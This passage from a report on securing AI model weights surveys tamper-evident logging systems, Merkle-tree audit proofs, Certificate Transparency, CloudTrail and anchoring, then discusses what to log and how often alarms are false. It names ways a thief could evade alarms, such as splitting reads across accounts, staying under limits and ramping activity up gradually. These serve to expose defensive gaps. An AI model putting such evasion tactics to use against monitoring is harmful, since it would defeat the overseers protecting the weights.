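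KennyLoggings, the defence that Paccagnella and colleagues proposed, moves the tagging into the kernel. When a program makes a system call, the kernel creates the entry and attaches a MAC under a single-use key before putting the entry in the queue. An intruder who arrives while the entry is waiting can still delete it, but an auditor can detect the gap. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports an extra 340 nanoseconds per event and an overall overhead of 8–11% for programs that generate many log entries. The slowdown is greater when many threads run at once, because they have to take turns at the signing step. Reading a single byte took 20–48% longer, depending on the number of threads.

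To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 secret keys in advance and stores them in 3.2 megabytes of kernel memory. Storing so many keys gives an intruder more to find with a side-channel attack, which infers the contents of memory indirectly, for instance from small differences in timing. Because KennyLoggings stores its tags in plain form beside the entries, it is also still vulnerable to truncation.

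QuickLog2 (2022), by Hoang and colleagues, resists truncation by replacing the separate tags with one aggregate. It combines tags with XOR, a very fast bit-by-bit operation. Because XOR ignores order, an intruder could swap two entries that shared a key without changing the aggregate. QuickLog2 prevents this by using each key only once. It keeps 48 bytes of secrets and signs a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

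These designs prevent undetected changes to the queue, but entries can still be lost by accident. A crash can destroy tags that existed only in memory, and the log then fails its check as if it had been tampered with. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) call such false alarms a major weakness of tamper-evident logs, because crashes are common and administrators already deal with too many alerts. They were presenting a rival design, but the problem would also matter for an AI developer, because an analyst with an hour for triage could spend much of it working out whether an intruder or a faulty machine caused the failed check.

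### Nitro, and logs under heavy load

Overload causes a similar problem. When a busy machine produces entries faster than the logger can process them, the logger drops the surplus. According to Mishra and Sekar, losing one record in the older designs makes it impossible to verify the records that follow.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a system called Nitro to cope with heavy loads. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel, so administrators don't have to modify and rebuild the kernel as they do for KennyLoggings and QuickLog2. Nitro differs from those systems in four main ways:

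- Each processor core has its own key and running tag, and signs only the entries it produces. Cores no longer have to take turns.
- Entries are much smaller. In a test that simulates a mail server, they averaged 24 bytes, against 850 for the standard Linux logger, auditd. Smaller entries take less time to sign.
- Signed entries wait in memory in two stages. Each core empties its buffer into a shared one every 200 milliseconds, and the shared buffer goes to storage every second. Fewer transfers mean less work for the machine.
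- From time to time, Nitro saves an encrypted copy of the running tag. An auditor can recompute these saved tags, find the last one that matches, and trust every entry up to that point that the machine wrote before the takeover.

The saved tags reduce the all-or-nothing problem of aggregates. They need to be encrypted because an intruder could otherwise replace the current tag with an old one and shorten the log to match.

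On seven stress tests, Zhao and colleagues report a 10- to 25-fold improvement over existing systems, and on everyday workloads such as web browsing and file compression a 2- to 10-fold one. These ratios describe overhead, the extra processor time that logging consumes, so they don't mean that the whole machine runs 25 times faster. The stress tests also measured how many entries each system lost:

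| System | Tamper-evident | Entries lost across the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro | yes | 0–2.2% |
| eAudit | no | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | yes | 10–52% |
| QuickLog2 | yes | 31–98% |

Nitro lost almost no entries in the loss tests, and plain eAudit lost almost as few. QuickLog2 lost 31–98% because it builds on auditd, which discards entries under load. The paper's introduction attributes QuickLog2's range to "other logging systems" in general, and the paper also attributes losses of up to 98% to KennyLoggings, which was not in the loss tests. The table does show that adding cryptography to a fast logger can ruin it. Nitro's designers avoided this by building the logger and its cryptography together. The tests were deliberately extreme, so an ordinary server would probably lose far fewer entries with any of these systems.

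Nitro keeps about 1.2 kilobytes of secret keys and state on a machine with 36 logical cores, compared with 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings. QuickLog2 needs only 48 bytes. Nitro needs more than QuickLog2 because it keeps separate secrets for each core to increase speed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Nitro against two known attack scenarios, twenty times each. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries. In these trials it saved a tag for every entry, but the design calls for saving tags only occasionally, so in normal use an auditor would know less exactly where the tampering began.

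A variant called Nitro-R discards an entry if the same process has made the same call with the same details within the past second. This removed 88% of log entries in the stress tests and 50% in everyday use. Because it discards repeated file reads, Nitro-R is a poor choice for a server where the number of reads may be the evidence. Zhao and colleagues recommend plain Nitro when log integrity matters most.

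Another, less obvious drawback of Nitro's buffers is that entries can sit in memory for more than a second before they reach storage. During that time, an intruder can't alter them undetected but can destroy them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software alone can't stop an intruder from wiping a log. They say that being able to identify genuine entries is most useful when the machine also sends its log, within a short, fixed delay, to hardware that cannot erase it.

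### Putting entries out of reach

The simplest way to make a log tamper-proof is to send each entry to another machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey thought that a fast, reliable and constant connection would make their scheme unnecessary. Electronic wallets in 1998 had no such connection, but servers in a data centre usually do.

But sending entries one at a time is slow. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second, and each transfer adds a fixed overhead, however small the message. On one storage connection they tested, the machine moved data 78 times faster in 1-megabyte messages than in 512-byte ones. Logging systems therefore send entries in batches, often tens of seconds apart, which leaves the newest batch exposed to tampering until it is sent.

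Mishra and Sekar reduced that delay with WinSeal, which runs on ordinary Linux and sends entries to a locked-down server. Its tamper window was between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with a peak below 10. Even a brief network interruption makes the window longer, because entries pile up on the machine under attack. WinSeal can therefore also tag each entry using a key that depends on its sequence number, so an auditor can still verify the rest if a few entries go missing.

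Write-once drives don't need a network. They accept new data but cannot change or erase what they already hold. When one fills up, somebody has to replace it by hand. Remote administrators also have to read the log through the machine's operating system, and they can't tell whether what they receive came from the drive if an intruder controls that system.

Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog to remove these drawbacks, using a small separate computer attached to the machine by USB. The device accepts new entries but deletes old ones only on an authenticated request from an administrator, who can also retrieve the log over a secure connection. HardLog treats some events as critical, mainly starting a program and changing permissions, because intruders typically need them to gain control. The kernel pauses such an event until the device has stored every entry collected so far. Entries for other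 events, such as file reads, reach the device within 15 milliseconds.

That division is slightly awkward for stolen weights, because a file read is the event an investigator wants to see. But a thief who copies terabytes makes many reads, so losing those from the last 15 milliseconds before a takeover hardly matters. Losing the few entries that show how the intruder gained control would be more serious.

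In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), including all three designers of HardLog, considered even 15 milliseconds too long. On their machine, a simple tampering attempt took only about 5 milliseconds. Their system, OmniLog, uses features of existing processors to run a small monitor with more privileges than the operating system. The monitor copies each entry into protected memory before the event goes ahead, and trusted software later moves it to a drive that the operating system cannot reach. Working in memory avoids the fixed overhead of a network or storage transfer, which makes it practical to protect every system call this way.

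| System | When an entry is out of reach | Slowdown | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinSeal | After 0.7–5 ms | 9.5%, or 15% with tags | A constant connection to a secure server |
| HardLog | Before a critical event, otherwise within 15 ms | 6.3% | An extra device and a modified kernel |
| OmniLog | Before every event | 3.2–3.6% | A monitor beneath the operating system and a protected drive |

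The slowdowns can't be used to rank the systems fairly, because each team measured its own system on its own machines, with different programs and sets of events. WinSeal's tests used every core and made unusually many system calls. The programs were mostly web servers, databases and similar software, so the slowdown on a server that holds checkpoints or runs a large model is unknown.

For an AI developer, fast remote copies look like the most practical choice, because the network already exists and WinSeal needs no special hardware. Tags are still worth adding for entries that haven't yet left the machine. Mishra and Sekar recommend both for high-value machines, and Hoang and colleagues suggest combining QuickLog2 with HardLog. The server that receives the copies then becomes the obvious target, so it needs different administrators from the machines it protects. Even then, an outsider has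 to trust its operator not to rewrite the log.

### Break-ins that leave no entry

Protecting a log doesn't help if the system never recorded the event. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published Linux kernel exploits spanning about 15 years and listed the system calls in each. They compared these calls with seven sets of logging rules from security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier research on secure logs.

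The best set of rules covered an average of 15.4% of the calls in an exploit. Five of the seven sets would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the exploits, and the worst missed 122 of the 164 completely. The rules from academic research had the fewest complete misses, at 11.

Gandhi and colleagues got these results by comparing lists and did not run the exploits and inspect the logs. They describe their sample as small compared with the hundreds of kernel vulnerabilities discovered each year. Low coverage may be less damaging than it sounds, because one suspicious entry can be enough to start an investigation. But the people who wrote these exploits published them as demonstrations and did not try to avoid logging, whereas a capable thief would.

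The exploits used 146 different system calls, so Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a logger has to record every call to get high coverage. When they set auditd to do this on a machine running memcached, a common program for holding data in memory, the overhead reached 261% and the test produced 2.2 gibibytes of log in 60 seconds. At that rate, one server would produce more than three terabytes of log a day, compared with one terabyte for the model in the earlier example.

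## Tree-structured logs and outside witnesses

Forward integrity protects a log only if whoever holds the starting key is honest, because that person could rewrite any entry with a valid tag. At an AI developer, that person might be the insider stealing the weights. The company itself might also want to hide an embarrassing entry from a regulator. Signatures alone don't solve this, because an operator who holds the signing key can also sign the rewritten log.

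An outside auditor can detect a rewritten log by keeping an old signed fingerprint of it and checking that the current log is consistent with that fingerprint. With a hash chain, the auditor needs every entry written since the fingerprint was made. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree, so the auditor needs only a few dozen hashes.

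### The history tree

A Merkle tree starts with one hash for each log entry. The software hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. Crosby and Wallach's version, the history tree, fills from left to right, and once a branch is full, its hash never changes.

The design has three roles. Clients, such as storage servers, produce entries. The logger stores the entries and builds the tree. After each new entry, it signs the root together with the entry's number to produce a commitment. Auditors collect commitments and ask the logger for proofs.

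The design works even if the logger is completely dishonest, but it needs clients that behave correctly while submitting an entry and at least one incorruptible auditor. Clients must also send each commitment to the auditors immediately. Otherwise, an intruder who later controls both the client and the logger could roll back the log, and no outsider would have a commitment that contradicts the altered version.

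Auditors can ask for two kinds of proof, each a short list of hashes. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier version without changing it.

### From three entries to seven

Suppose a log holds the three true entries from the earlier example, with the 4.8 GB read in second place, and an auditor has the signed root R3. Four more entries arrive and the logger signs a new root, R7. Below, h2 is the hash of entry 2, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and so on:

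```
 three entries               seven entries

      R3                           R7
     /  \                    /            \
   h12   h3              h1234            h567
   / \                   /    \           /  \
  h1  h2               h12    h34       h56   h7
                       / \    / \       / \
                      h1 h2  h3 h4     h5 h6
```

Crosby and Wallach pair a leftover hash such as h7 with an empty marker. The diagram uses a simpler rule, in which a hash without a partner moves up unchanged. This rule comes from the 2021 Certificate Transparency standard, published by the IETF, an internet standards body.

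To prove consistency, the logger sends the auditor five hashes: h12, h3, h4, h56 and h7. The auditor then computes both roots:

```
old root:   H(h12, h3)          must equal R3

new root:   h34   = H(h3, h4)
            h1234 = H(h12, h34)
            h567  = H(h56, h7)
            H(h1234, h567)      must equal R7
```

Both calculations use the same h12 and h3, so if both results match the signed roots, the first three entries are identical in the two logs.

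Suppose an administrator changed 4.8 GB to 4.8 MB in entry 2 before the logger signed R7. The rebuilt tree would have a different h12, which no longer gives R3, and the original h12 wouldn't give R7. Finding a set of hashes that gives both would require breaking the hash function, so the auditor can detect the change without seeing any entries.

A dishonest logger may ignore requests, which looks like an outage. Under the IETF standard, parties that monitor a log should treat it as misbehaviour if new entries stay unavailable for an extended period. The standard also shortens the proof to four hashes by replacing h56 and h7 with h567.

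An inclusion proof works the same way. To show that entry 2 is in the seven-entry log, the logger sends the entry with h1, h34 and h567. The auditor hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1, h34 and h567 in turn, and compares the result with R7.

### What the proofs cost

Each doubling of the log adds about one hash to a proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs roughly log2(n) hashes, or about 27 for 80 million entries. Crosby and Wallach measured an average of 3,100 bytes for a complete proof about a random entry in a log of that size. The proof is larger than 27 hashes partly because it also covers the path to the newest entry and includes labels for searching. With a hash chain, the same proof would contain 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

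The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core and spent 83% of its time on signatures. The rate rose to 10,500 when another machine or core did the signing. Crosby and Wallach estimated that it would reach 17,000 if the logger signed only one root in sixteen under heavy load. The tree took 13.6 GB, almost as much space as the 14 GB log.

Those figures come from a desktop computer of the 2000s, so current hardware should do considerably better. But a developer's many machines could together produce entries faster than one logger can process them. Each server could hash each second's entries as a batch and submit only the hash to the central tree. An investigator would then need the whole batch to check one entry, unless the server also arranged the batch as a small tree.

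### Why someone has to check

Tampering with a tree-structured log goes undetected until someone asks for a proof. A logger's operator who knows that nobody will ever audit a commitment can tamper freely with the entries it covers.

Auditors could save effort by checking entries at random. Suppose an intruder alters m of n stored entries but leaves the tree's hashes alone. Each random request for an inclusion proof has a chance of m/n of hitting an altered entry, so the chance that k requests all miss is:

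`chance of missing = (1 − m/n)^k`

If an intruder alters 10 entries in a million, 100,000 checks have a 37% chance of missing all of them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 460,000 checks. If the intruder alters only one entry, 100,000 checks have a 90% chance of missing it.

Crosby and Wallach say that a logger that tampers regularly has almost no chance of going undetected when auditors check a random sample of commitments. But a thief covering their tracks may only need to tamper once, so random checks are a weak defence for a log of access to weights. It is better to check every entry about the weight files, or to recompute the root from the whole log at intervals. If the thief also rebuilds the tree to match the altered entries, a consistency proof against an older root catches even a single change.

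Teams can check recent entries faster than older ones. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the disk. At those rates, 100,000 checks take 12 seconds for entries in memory and 52 minutes for entries on disk. An analyst with an hour for triage should probably start with the newest entries.

### Split views

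A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. The company's security team sees one that contains the 4.8 GB read, and a regulator sees one that leaves it out. The operator signs roots for both and from then on only appends to them. Each reader receives valid proofs because each log is consistent with its own earlier versions. This is called a split view, and nobody can detect it by checking only one of the logs.

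Readers have to compare roots to catch it. In a gossip system, clients and auditors share the signed roots they receive with one another. If two signed roots for the same number of entries differ, the pair is evidence against the operator, since nobody else should have the signing key. Alternatively, the operator can publish each root where everyone sees the same copy. Crosby and Wallach mention Surety, a timestamping company that printed its current fingerprint in a newspaper weekly.

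Witnesses can stop readers from accepting a split view. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed. When a new root arrives, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the old root and the new one, and countersigns the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if it carries enough countersignatures.

Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder to produce but makes the log less tolerant of offline witnesses. If three of five witnesses must sign, any two groups of three share at least one member, so a split view needs at least one witness to sign both versions. In general, two groups of q out of N witnesses share at least 2q − N members. Requiring four of five raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed to three, but then readers can't accept new roots whenever two witnesses are offline.

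### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies the history tree to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a wrongly issued one can let an impostor pose as a bank. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any issued in its name that it didn't request.

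Under the IETF standard, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to add it to the tree within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. Monitors read every new entry and check that the tree matches the signed root. Because a log may show readers a root as old as the merge delay, someone can use a bad certificate for up to twice that long before monitors can see it. For logs of a newer type, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* sets the maximum merge delay at one minute, so the worst case is two minutes if the log follows the rules.

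The standard is weakest on split views, where a log shows different versions to different people. It lists them as misbehaviour and names gossip as the way to detect them, but calls gossip an active area of research and doesn't define a method. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency systems, cites a proof that a dishonest log cannot present split views without being detected. In practice, detection still depends on someone comparing the roots. Websites can also present promises from several logs, which makes it harder for a dishonest authority to succeed with the help of one dishonest log.

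The system is widely used and still changing. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Chrome's rules required authorities to log all website certificates by 15 June 2026. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that the authority Let's Encrypt would close its older logs by the end of February 2026 and write only to the newer type. *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025), a November post on behalf of the Chrome team, reported that Chrome had accepted logs of the newer type from three operators.

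When the newsletter publisher Feisty Duck described the weaknesses of the certificate log system, only five organisations ran the logs that held most certificates. It reported that operators had constant trouble with databases, storage limits and outages, and that some failures had forced them to retire a log. A developer that copies this design should expect accidents like these to cause false alarms.

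Browsers also help enforce Certificate Transparency. They can reject certificates that lack a log's signed commitment to record them, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to submit them. A company's internal log has no such enforcement, but a developer could add something similar by having its storage servers withhold a weight file until the logger returns a signed commitment for the request. This would slow each read a little, and a logger outage would block access to the weights. An intruder who already controls the storage server could also bypass the check.

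Detecting misconduct doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The IETF standard doesn't specify what an auditor should do after a failed check. Hicks describes research finding that replacing formal audits of English local authorities with a duty to publish data weakened accountability. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance who receives a failed proof and what that person must do.

### CloudTrail and trust in the cloud operator

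Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a simpler arrangement in CloudTrail, its service for logging activity in a customer's cloud account. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service delivers a digest file every hour that lists that hour's log files and their hashes. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links them in a chain. AWS signs each digest with a private key that the customer never holds.

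This protects the log from the customer's own administrators. Someone who alters or deletes a log file cannot produce a matching digest. AWS sends a digest even for an hour without activity, so an intruder can't explain a missing one by saying that nothing happened. The check has several gaps, though:

- An administrator can switch off validation or stop logging altogether. AWS then creates no digests for that period, and a new chain begins when validation resumes. The gap is visible, but nobody can verify what happened in it.
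- The standard tool checks only the log files that a digest lists, as AWS warns. It ignores a forged file that an intruder has placed beside the real ones. Investigators have to confirm that each file they rely on appears in the tool's full output.
- The tool can't check files that someone has moved or downloaded. Investigators should validate the logs where they are before copying them as evidence, or write their own tool.
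- A delivery fault can make the chain look broken for a while, since AWS may deliver late digests out of order.

CloudTrail keeps the digests in the customer's own storage, where an intruder might delete them. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* suggests turning on the MFA Delete setting for extra protection.

CloudTrail suits a developer that rents machines from AWS and worries about its own staff. It offers much less protection against a dishonest AWS employee, because AWS both writes and signs the log. An outsider investigating AWS would have the same problem.

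### Anchoring roots in public

An operator can also anchor its roots by writing them to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes anchoring for the logs of AI agents, for cases where two companies dispute what an agent did and neither accepts the other's records.

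Their system records each action an agent takes, including which tool it used, whether a person approved it, and what changed. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then hashes the tree's root M_t with the previous batch's result R_{t-1} to get `R_t = H(M_t, R_{t-1})`, and writes R_t to the blockchain with a pointer to the previous one. Each R_t is 32 bytes, and the log entries stay private.

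More frequent anchoring leaves less time for undetected changes but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the fees for 100,000 entries arriving at one a second. The cheaper option is a second network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain:

| Entries per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
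|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The price depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries. At these rates, anchoring one root a minute would cost a developer about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network and about $9,900 a day on Ethereum. Fees vary a lot, so these estimates are rough.

In a test with two versions of a log that split at ten different points, anchoring exposed every split, and the other configurations exposed none. This is expected because any difference between the versions changes the root. The entries were artificial, and the researchers didn't experimentally compare their system with witnesses or signed digests.

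Anchoring also leaves an operator some ways to cheat. The operator can delay an anchor to gain time to edit the log, so someone has to watch for late anchors. Readers must also know which blockchain account belongs to the log, or the operator could anchor a second version under another account. Actions that bypass the recorder never appear in the log, so anchoring can't expose them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage and a hash chain are enough for internal audits, and that a shared log or timestamping service may be cheaper when the parties already agree on an auditor. A developer that reports to one known regulator therefore has little need for a blockchain. Anchoring logs in a blockchain makes more sense when developers or governments can't agree on a witness.

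### Choosing witnesses for an AI developer

A developer reveals very little by sending out roots. A root is a few dozen bytes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the entries. A signed root usually includes the number of entries, from which outsiders might guess how busy the company is. Proofs reveal slightly more. The inclusion proof for entry 2 contains h1, and someone who suspects what entry 1 says could hash likely versions until one matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

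Several kinds of organisation could act as a witness:

- A separate team inside the company can catch a single dishonest administrator. It is less useful if senior management wants the log changed.
- An accounting firm is further removed, though the developer pays it. Crosby and Wallach imagined such firms auditing their corporate customers' logs.
- A cloud provider already runs reliable servers, but it is a poor choice if its staff also control the machines that hold the log.
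- A rival developer has every reason to report a failed proof, and the roots tell it almost nothing.
- A government agency can follow up a failure with legal powers, but a company may hesitate to give it an early view of every fault.

A mixture seems best, because these parties have different reasons to stay honest. Developers could also witness one another. Crosby and Wallach describe an earlier idea called timeline entanglement, in which each participant records the others' latest fingerprints in its own log. If two developers did this every hour, neither could rewrite last week's entries without contradicting the other's records.

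A witness protects more of the log when it receives roots more often. In the earlier example, the server logged the 4.8 GB read at 03:07 and the intruder took over at 03:09. If witnesses receive a root every minute, they have one covering the read by 03:08, and the intruder can't remove the entry unnoticed. With a daily root, an intruder who also gains control of the logger has most of a day to remove the entry unnoticed. With a root every minute, the witness can also raise an alarm within a minute or two if the logger stops, because the next root fails to arrive.

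A witness sees only hashes, so it will countersign a log full of false entries as long as each version extends the last.

### Finding every relevant entry, and deleting the rest

An investigator usually wants a complete list of reads of the weights, rather than one known entry. An ordinary history tree can prove that each entry on a list is genuine, but showing that the list is complete requires going through the whole log. Crosby and Wallach solved this by adding labels to the tree. For example, the logger can flag each entry that concerns a weight file and every branch that contains a flagged entry, and include the flags in the hashes. It can then answer a request by sending the flagged entries and only a summary of each unflagged branch. The auditor checks that none of the omitted branches carries a flag.

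The same flags make provable deletion possible, which is useful because few companies will want to keep a log of every system call for years. The logger can delete an unflagged branch and keep only the hash and label at its top. The root hashes still match, and if an auditor asks for a deleted entry, the logger can show that the entry was in an unflagged branch.

Crosby and Wallach tested this on a log of four million entries by deleting all entries except those from one machine. This left 1.9% of the entries, and the remaining tree was 2.3% of its original size. Producing the smaller tree took 14 seconds.

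The developer has to choose the labels when it creates the log and can't add new kinds later. Auditors must also finish any checks that use roots from a stretch of the log before that stretch is deleted, because the logger can't produce those proofs afterward. An intruder who could flag a read of the weights as routine would get the evidence deleted under the company's own rules, so auditors should recompute the flags from the entries before approving a deletion.

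Certificate Transparency operators delete in a cruder way. They divide their logs by period and close a whole section when its period has passed. *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) describes this for the 2025 sections of Let's Encrypt's logs. Old sections can remain available elsewhere; when Google shut down its own copies, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) directed readers to those at the Internet Archive. This method is easy to run, but it removes important entries along with routine ones unless someone keeps an archive. Under the IETF standard, operators publish a closed log's final root so that nobody can add entries later without detection.

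A developer can also make entries unreadable without removing them from the tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry under its own key, derived from a key for the whole batch. The developer can then give an auditor the keys to some entries without revealing the rest. To erase entries permanently, it must destroy the batch key, because anyone who has it can recompute the individual keys. Whether this satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances, and Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does. Whichever method a developer uses, it should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects a theft, because investigators may need entries that they can't recover from a proof of deletion.

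## What to record around model weights, and how it reveals theft

A developer has to choose what to log before a theft happens, because cryptography can't recover events that were never logged. Recording every system call would catch the most, but the resulting terabytes of logs can make the few entries an analyst needs hard to find. A shorter list of events covers most of the ways someone could access the weights.

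### Events worth recording

| Event | What an entry can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read of a weight file | Who read which part, how much and when | Whether someone copied the model from a server's memory, which takes no new read |
| Release of a decryption key | Which machine could open the weights from then on | What that machine did with them |
| New checkpoint copy | Where another set of weights now exists | Whether anyone needed it |
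| Login to a machine holding weights | Which account was there, and from what address | Who was at the keyboard |
| Approval by a second person | Who vouched for the access, and for what purpose | Whether the approver checked anything |
| Outgoing traffic per machine | How much data left, and where it went | What the data was, if the sender encrypted it |
| Change to the logging system | Who switched off, filtered or redirected the records | What happened in the meantime |

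An inference server reads the whole model whenever it restarts, so a complete read alone isn't suspicious. Which account did the reading, and how many different parts it has read so far, matter more. At 4.8 GB a part, as in the earlier log line, a 1 TB model has about 208 parts. An account that has read 150 of them over a month has most of the model, even if it never read more than a few in a day. The logging system should therefore keep a running count of the different parts each account has read, as well as the individual entries.

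Key releases are rarer than reads of the weights, which makes them easier to review. If the developer stores its weights encrypted, a machine needs a key from a separate key server before it can use them, and the key server logs each release. An intruder who controls only the storage server can't edit that log. But a machine that already has a key doesn't need to request another until it expires, so keys that expire after a few hours give a better record than keys that last for months.

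Investigators can use a hash to find identical copies of a checkpoint, but a careful thief would compress the checkpoint before sending it out, which changes the hash. It is safer to record every large new file on a machine that holds weights, whatever its hash.

Log entries are more useful when compared with related records. Each read of a file should follow an unexpired approval for that file. The number of bytes a server logs as sent should match the count measured on the network cable. If the server's log shows 9 GB and the cable counter shows 900 GB, the server's log is probably false. These comparisons require synchronized clocks, because a five-minute error can make a read appear to have happened before its approval.

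Alerts about changes to the logging system should go to people who don't administer it. Otherwise, the person who switched the log off may be the only one to receive the alert. The list also doesn't cover use of copies outside the data centre. Once a researcher has a copy of the weights on a laptop, opening it leaves no entry in central storage.

### Four kinds of alarm

Nobody can read millions of entries a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones.

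The simplest alarm is a fixed limit, for example 50 GB of weight reads per account per day. It works from the day someone switches it on, and an analyst can see at once why it fired. However, it misses anyone who stays below the limit. An insider who knows the limit can read 49 GB a day and copy a 1 TB model in three weeks, or use ten accounts and finish in just over two days. A second limit on total reads across all accounts helps detect someone using several accounts, but the developer has to set it high enough to allow ordinary work.

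A behavioural alarm compares the current activity of a person or machine with their past activity. If an engineer normally reads 6 GB a day, 40 GB is unusual, but it may be normal for a colleague who moves checkpoints between clusters. A theft by that colleague can look like normal work, so the alarm may miss it. New staff have no past activity to compare with. A thief can also avoid the alarm by increasing their reading gradually. For example, if the alarm fires when someone reads more than twice their average for the previous 30 days, a person who reads 2% more each day never sets it off, because each day's total is only about a third above that average. After four months, they are reading more than ten times as much as at the start.

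A decoy file has no legitimate use, so any attempt to open it is suspicious. A developer might create a folder that looks like the checkpoint of an unreleased model and fill it with random numbers. An intruder who is exploring or copying everything will probably open it, but an insider who knows which model is real will not. Backup programs and virus scanners also open decoys, and if they are exempt from alerts, an intruder who has taken over the backup account can open decoys undetected.

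The last kind of alarm fires when a regular entry or signed root fails to arrive. It catches an intruder who switches off logging, but not one who leaves the logger running and copies files under a valid account. A captured machine can also keep sending its regular entries with valid tags. Crashes and network faults can stop entries from arriving too, so the alarm will fire often on an unreliable network.

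None of the four helps much against a thief who hides weights in the model's answers to customers, because that traffic looks like normal business.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Thefts are so rare that almost every alarm is false, even if the detection software is very accurate. Suppose the machines around the weights produce 2 million events a day, and there is one real theft a year. If the software wrongly flags 0.01% of events and has a 90% chance of flagging the theft, it will raise about 200 false alarms a day and at most one true alarm a year.

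```
false alarms = 2,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200 a day, or 73,000 a year
real alarms  = 1 × 0.9            = 0.9 a year
73,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 81,000
```

About one alarm in 81,000 is real. If each takes an hour to triage, as in the earlier example, 200 alarms would fill the working day of 25 analysts. A team of five would have twelve minutes for each alarm, and after a few months of false alarms they would probably spend less.

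Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the catch rate. Even if the software caught every theft instead of 90%, only one alarm in 73,000 would be real. For one alarm in ten to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about eight events a year, or one in 90 million.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats a theft as a single event. A thief who reads 208 parts of a model gives the software 208 chances to raise an alarm, all on the same account. If 1,000 accounts share the 200 daily false alarms evenly, each gets one about every five days, so a dozen from one account in one night would stand out. Grouping alarms by account before anyone reviews them is probably the easiest improvement.

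The calculation may overstate the share of alarms that are real, because it assumes one theft a year. That rate is a guess, and it may be far too high for most developers. With one theft in ten years, only one alarm in about 811,000 would be real.

### Combining signals

Requiring several signals together removes a much larger share of false alarms than of real ones. Suppose an alarm starts with an unusual read. The team then checks whether the same machine also sent out an unusual amount of data and whether the read lacked a valid approval. The table assumes that each extra signal accompanies 90% of real thefts but only 1% of false alarms.

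| What must be true | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a theft | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual read | 73,000 | 90% | 1 in 81,000 |
| Unusual read and unusual traffic | 730 | 81% | 1 in 900 |
| Unusual read, unusual traffic and no approval | 7 | 73% | 1 in 11 |

The same result comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. A signal's strength is how often it accompanies a theft, divided by how often it accompanies harmless activity. The unusual read has a strength of 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000, and the other two have 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 each. With one theft among 730 million events a year:

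`(1 ÷ 730,000,000) × 9,000 × 90 × 90 ≈ 1 ÷ 10`

Odds of 1 to 10 mean one real alarm in eleven. An analyst can give each of those a full day.

Requiring signals to agree lowers the catch rate from 90% to 73%. A team could instead sound the alarm when either of two signals fires. If both are as accurate as the first, this catches 99% of thefts but roughly doubles the false alarms, and only about one alarm in 147,000 is real. A sensible compromise is to page someone at night only when signals agree, and to leave single signals for a daily review.

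These figures depend heavily on the signals being independent, which they often aren't in practice. Before a launch, an engineer may copy a checkpoint to a new cluster, which causes an unusual read and unusual traffic together. If unusual traffic accompanied half of the false alarms instead of 1%, the second row of the table would be one in 45,000, hardly better than the first. So it's worth choosing signals with different causes. A missing approval or a login from the wrong country is better evidence that an unusual read is theft than a second measure of the same copying is.

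Alarms are also more likely to be real if they cover fewer harmless events. If people reading weight files account for only 2,000 of the 2 million daily events, an alarm on those reads alone produces 73 false alarms a year at the same error rate. About one in 82 alarms would then be real, even without a second signal.

### What RAND recommends and what developers disclose

That arithmetic is a second reason to follow RAND's advice to keep few copies and admit few people. Removing a copy or account removes both a target and a source of false alarms. RAND's urgent priorities also include programmes against insider threats and outside teams that imitate realistic attackers. In 2024, RAND judged most of its priorities achievable within about a year and said that frontier developers had not yet fully put them in place.

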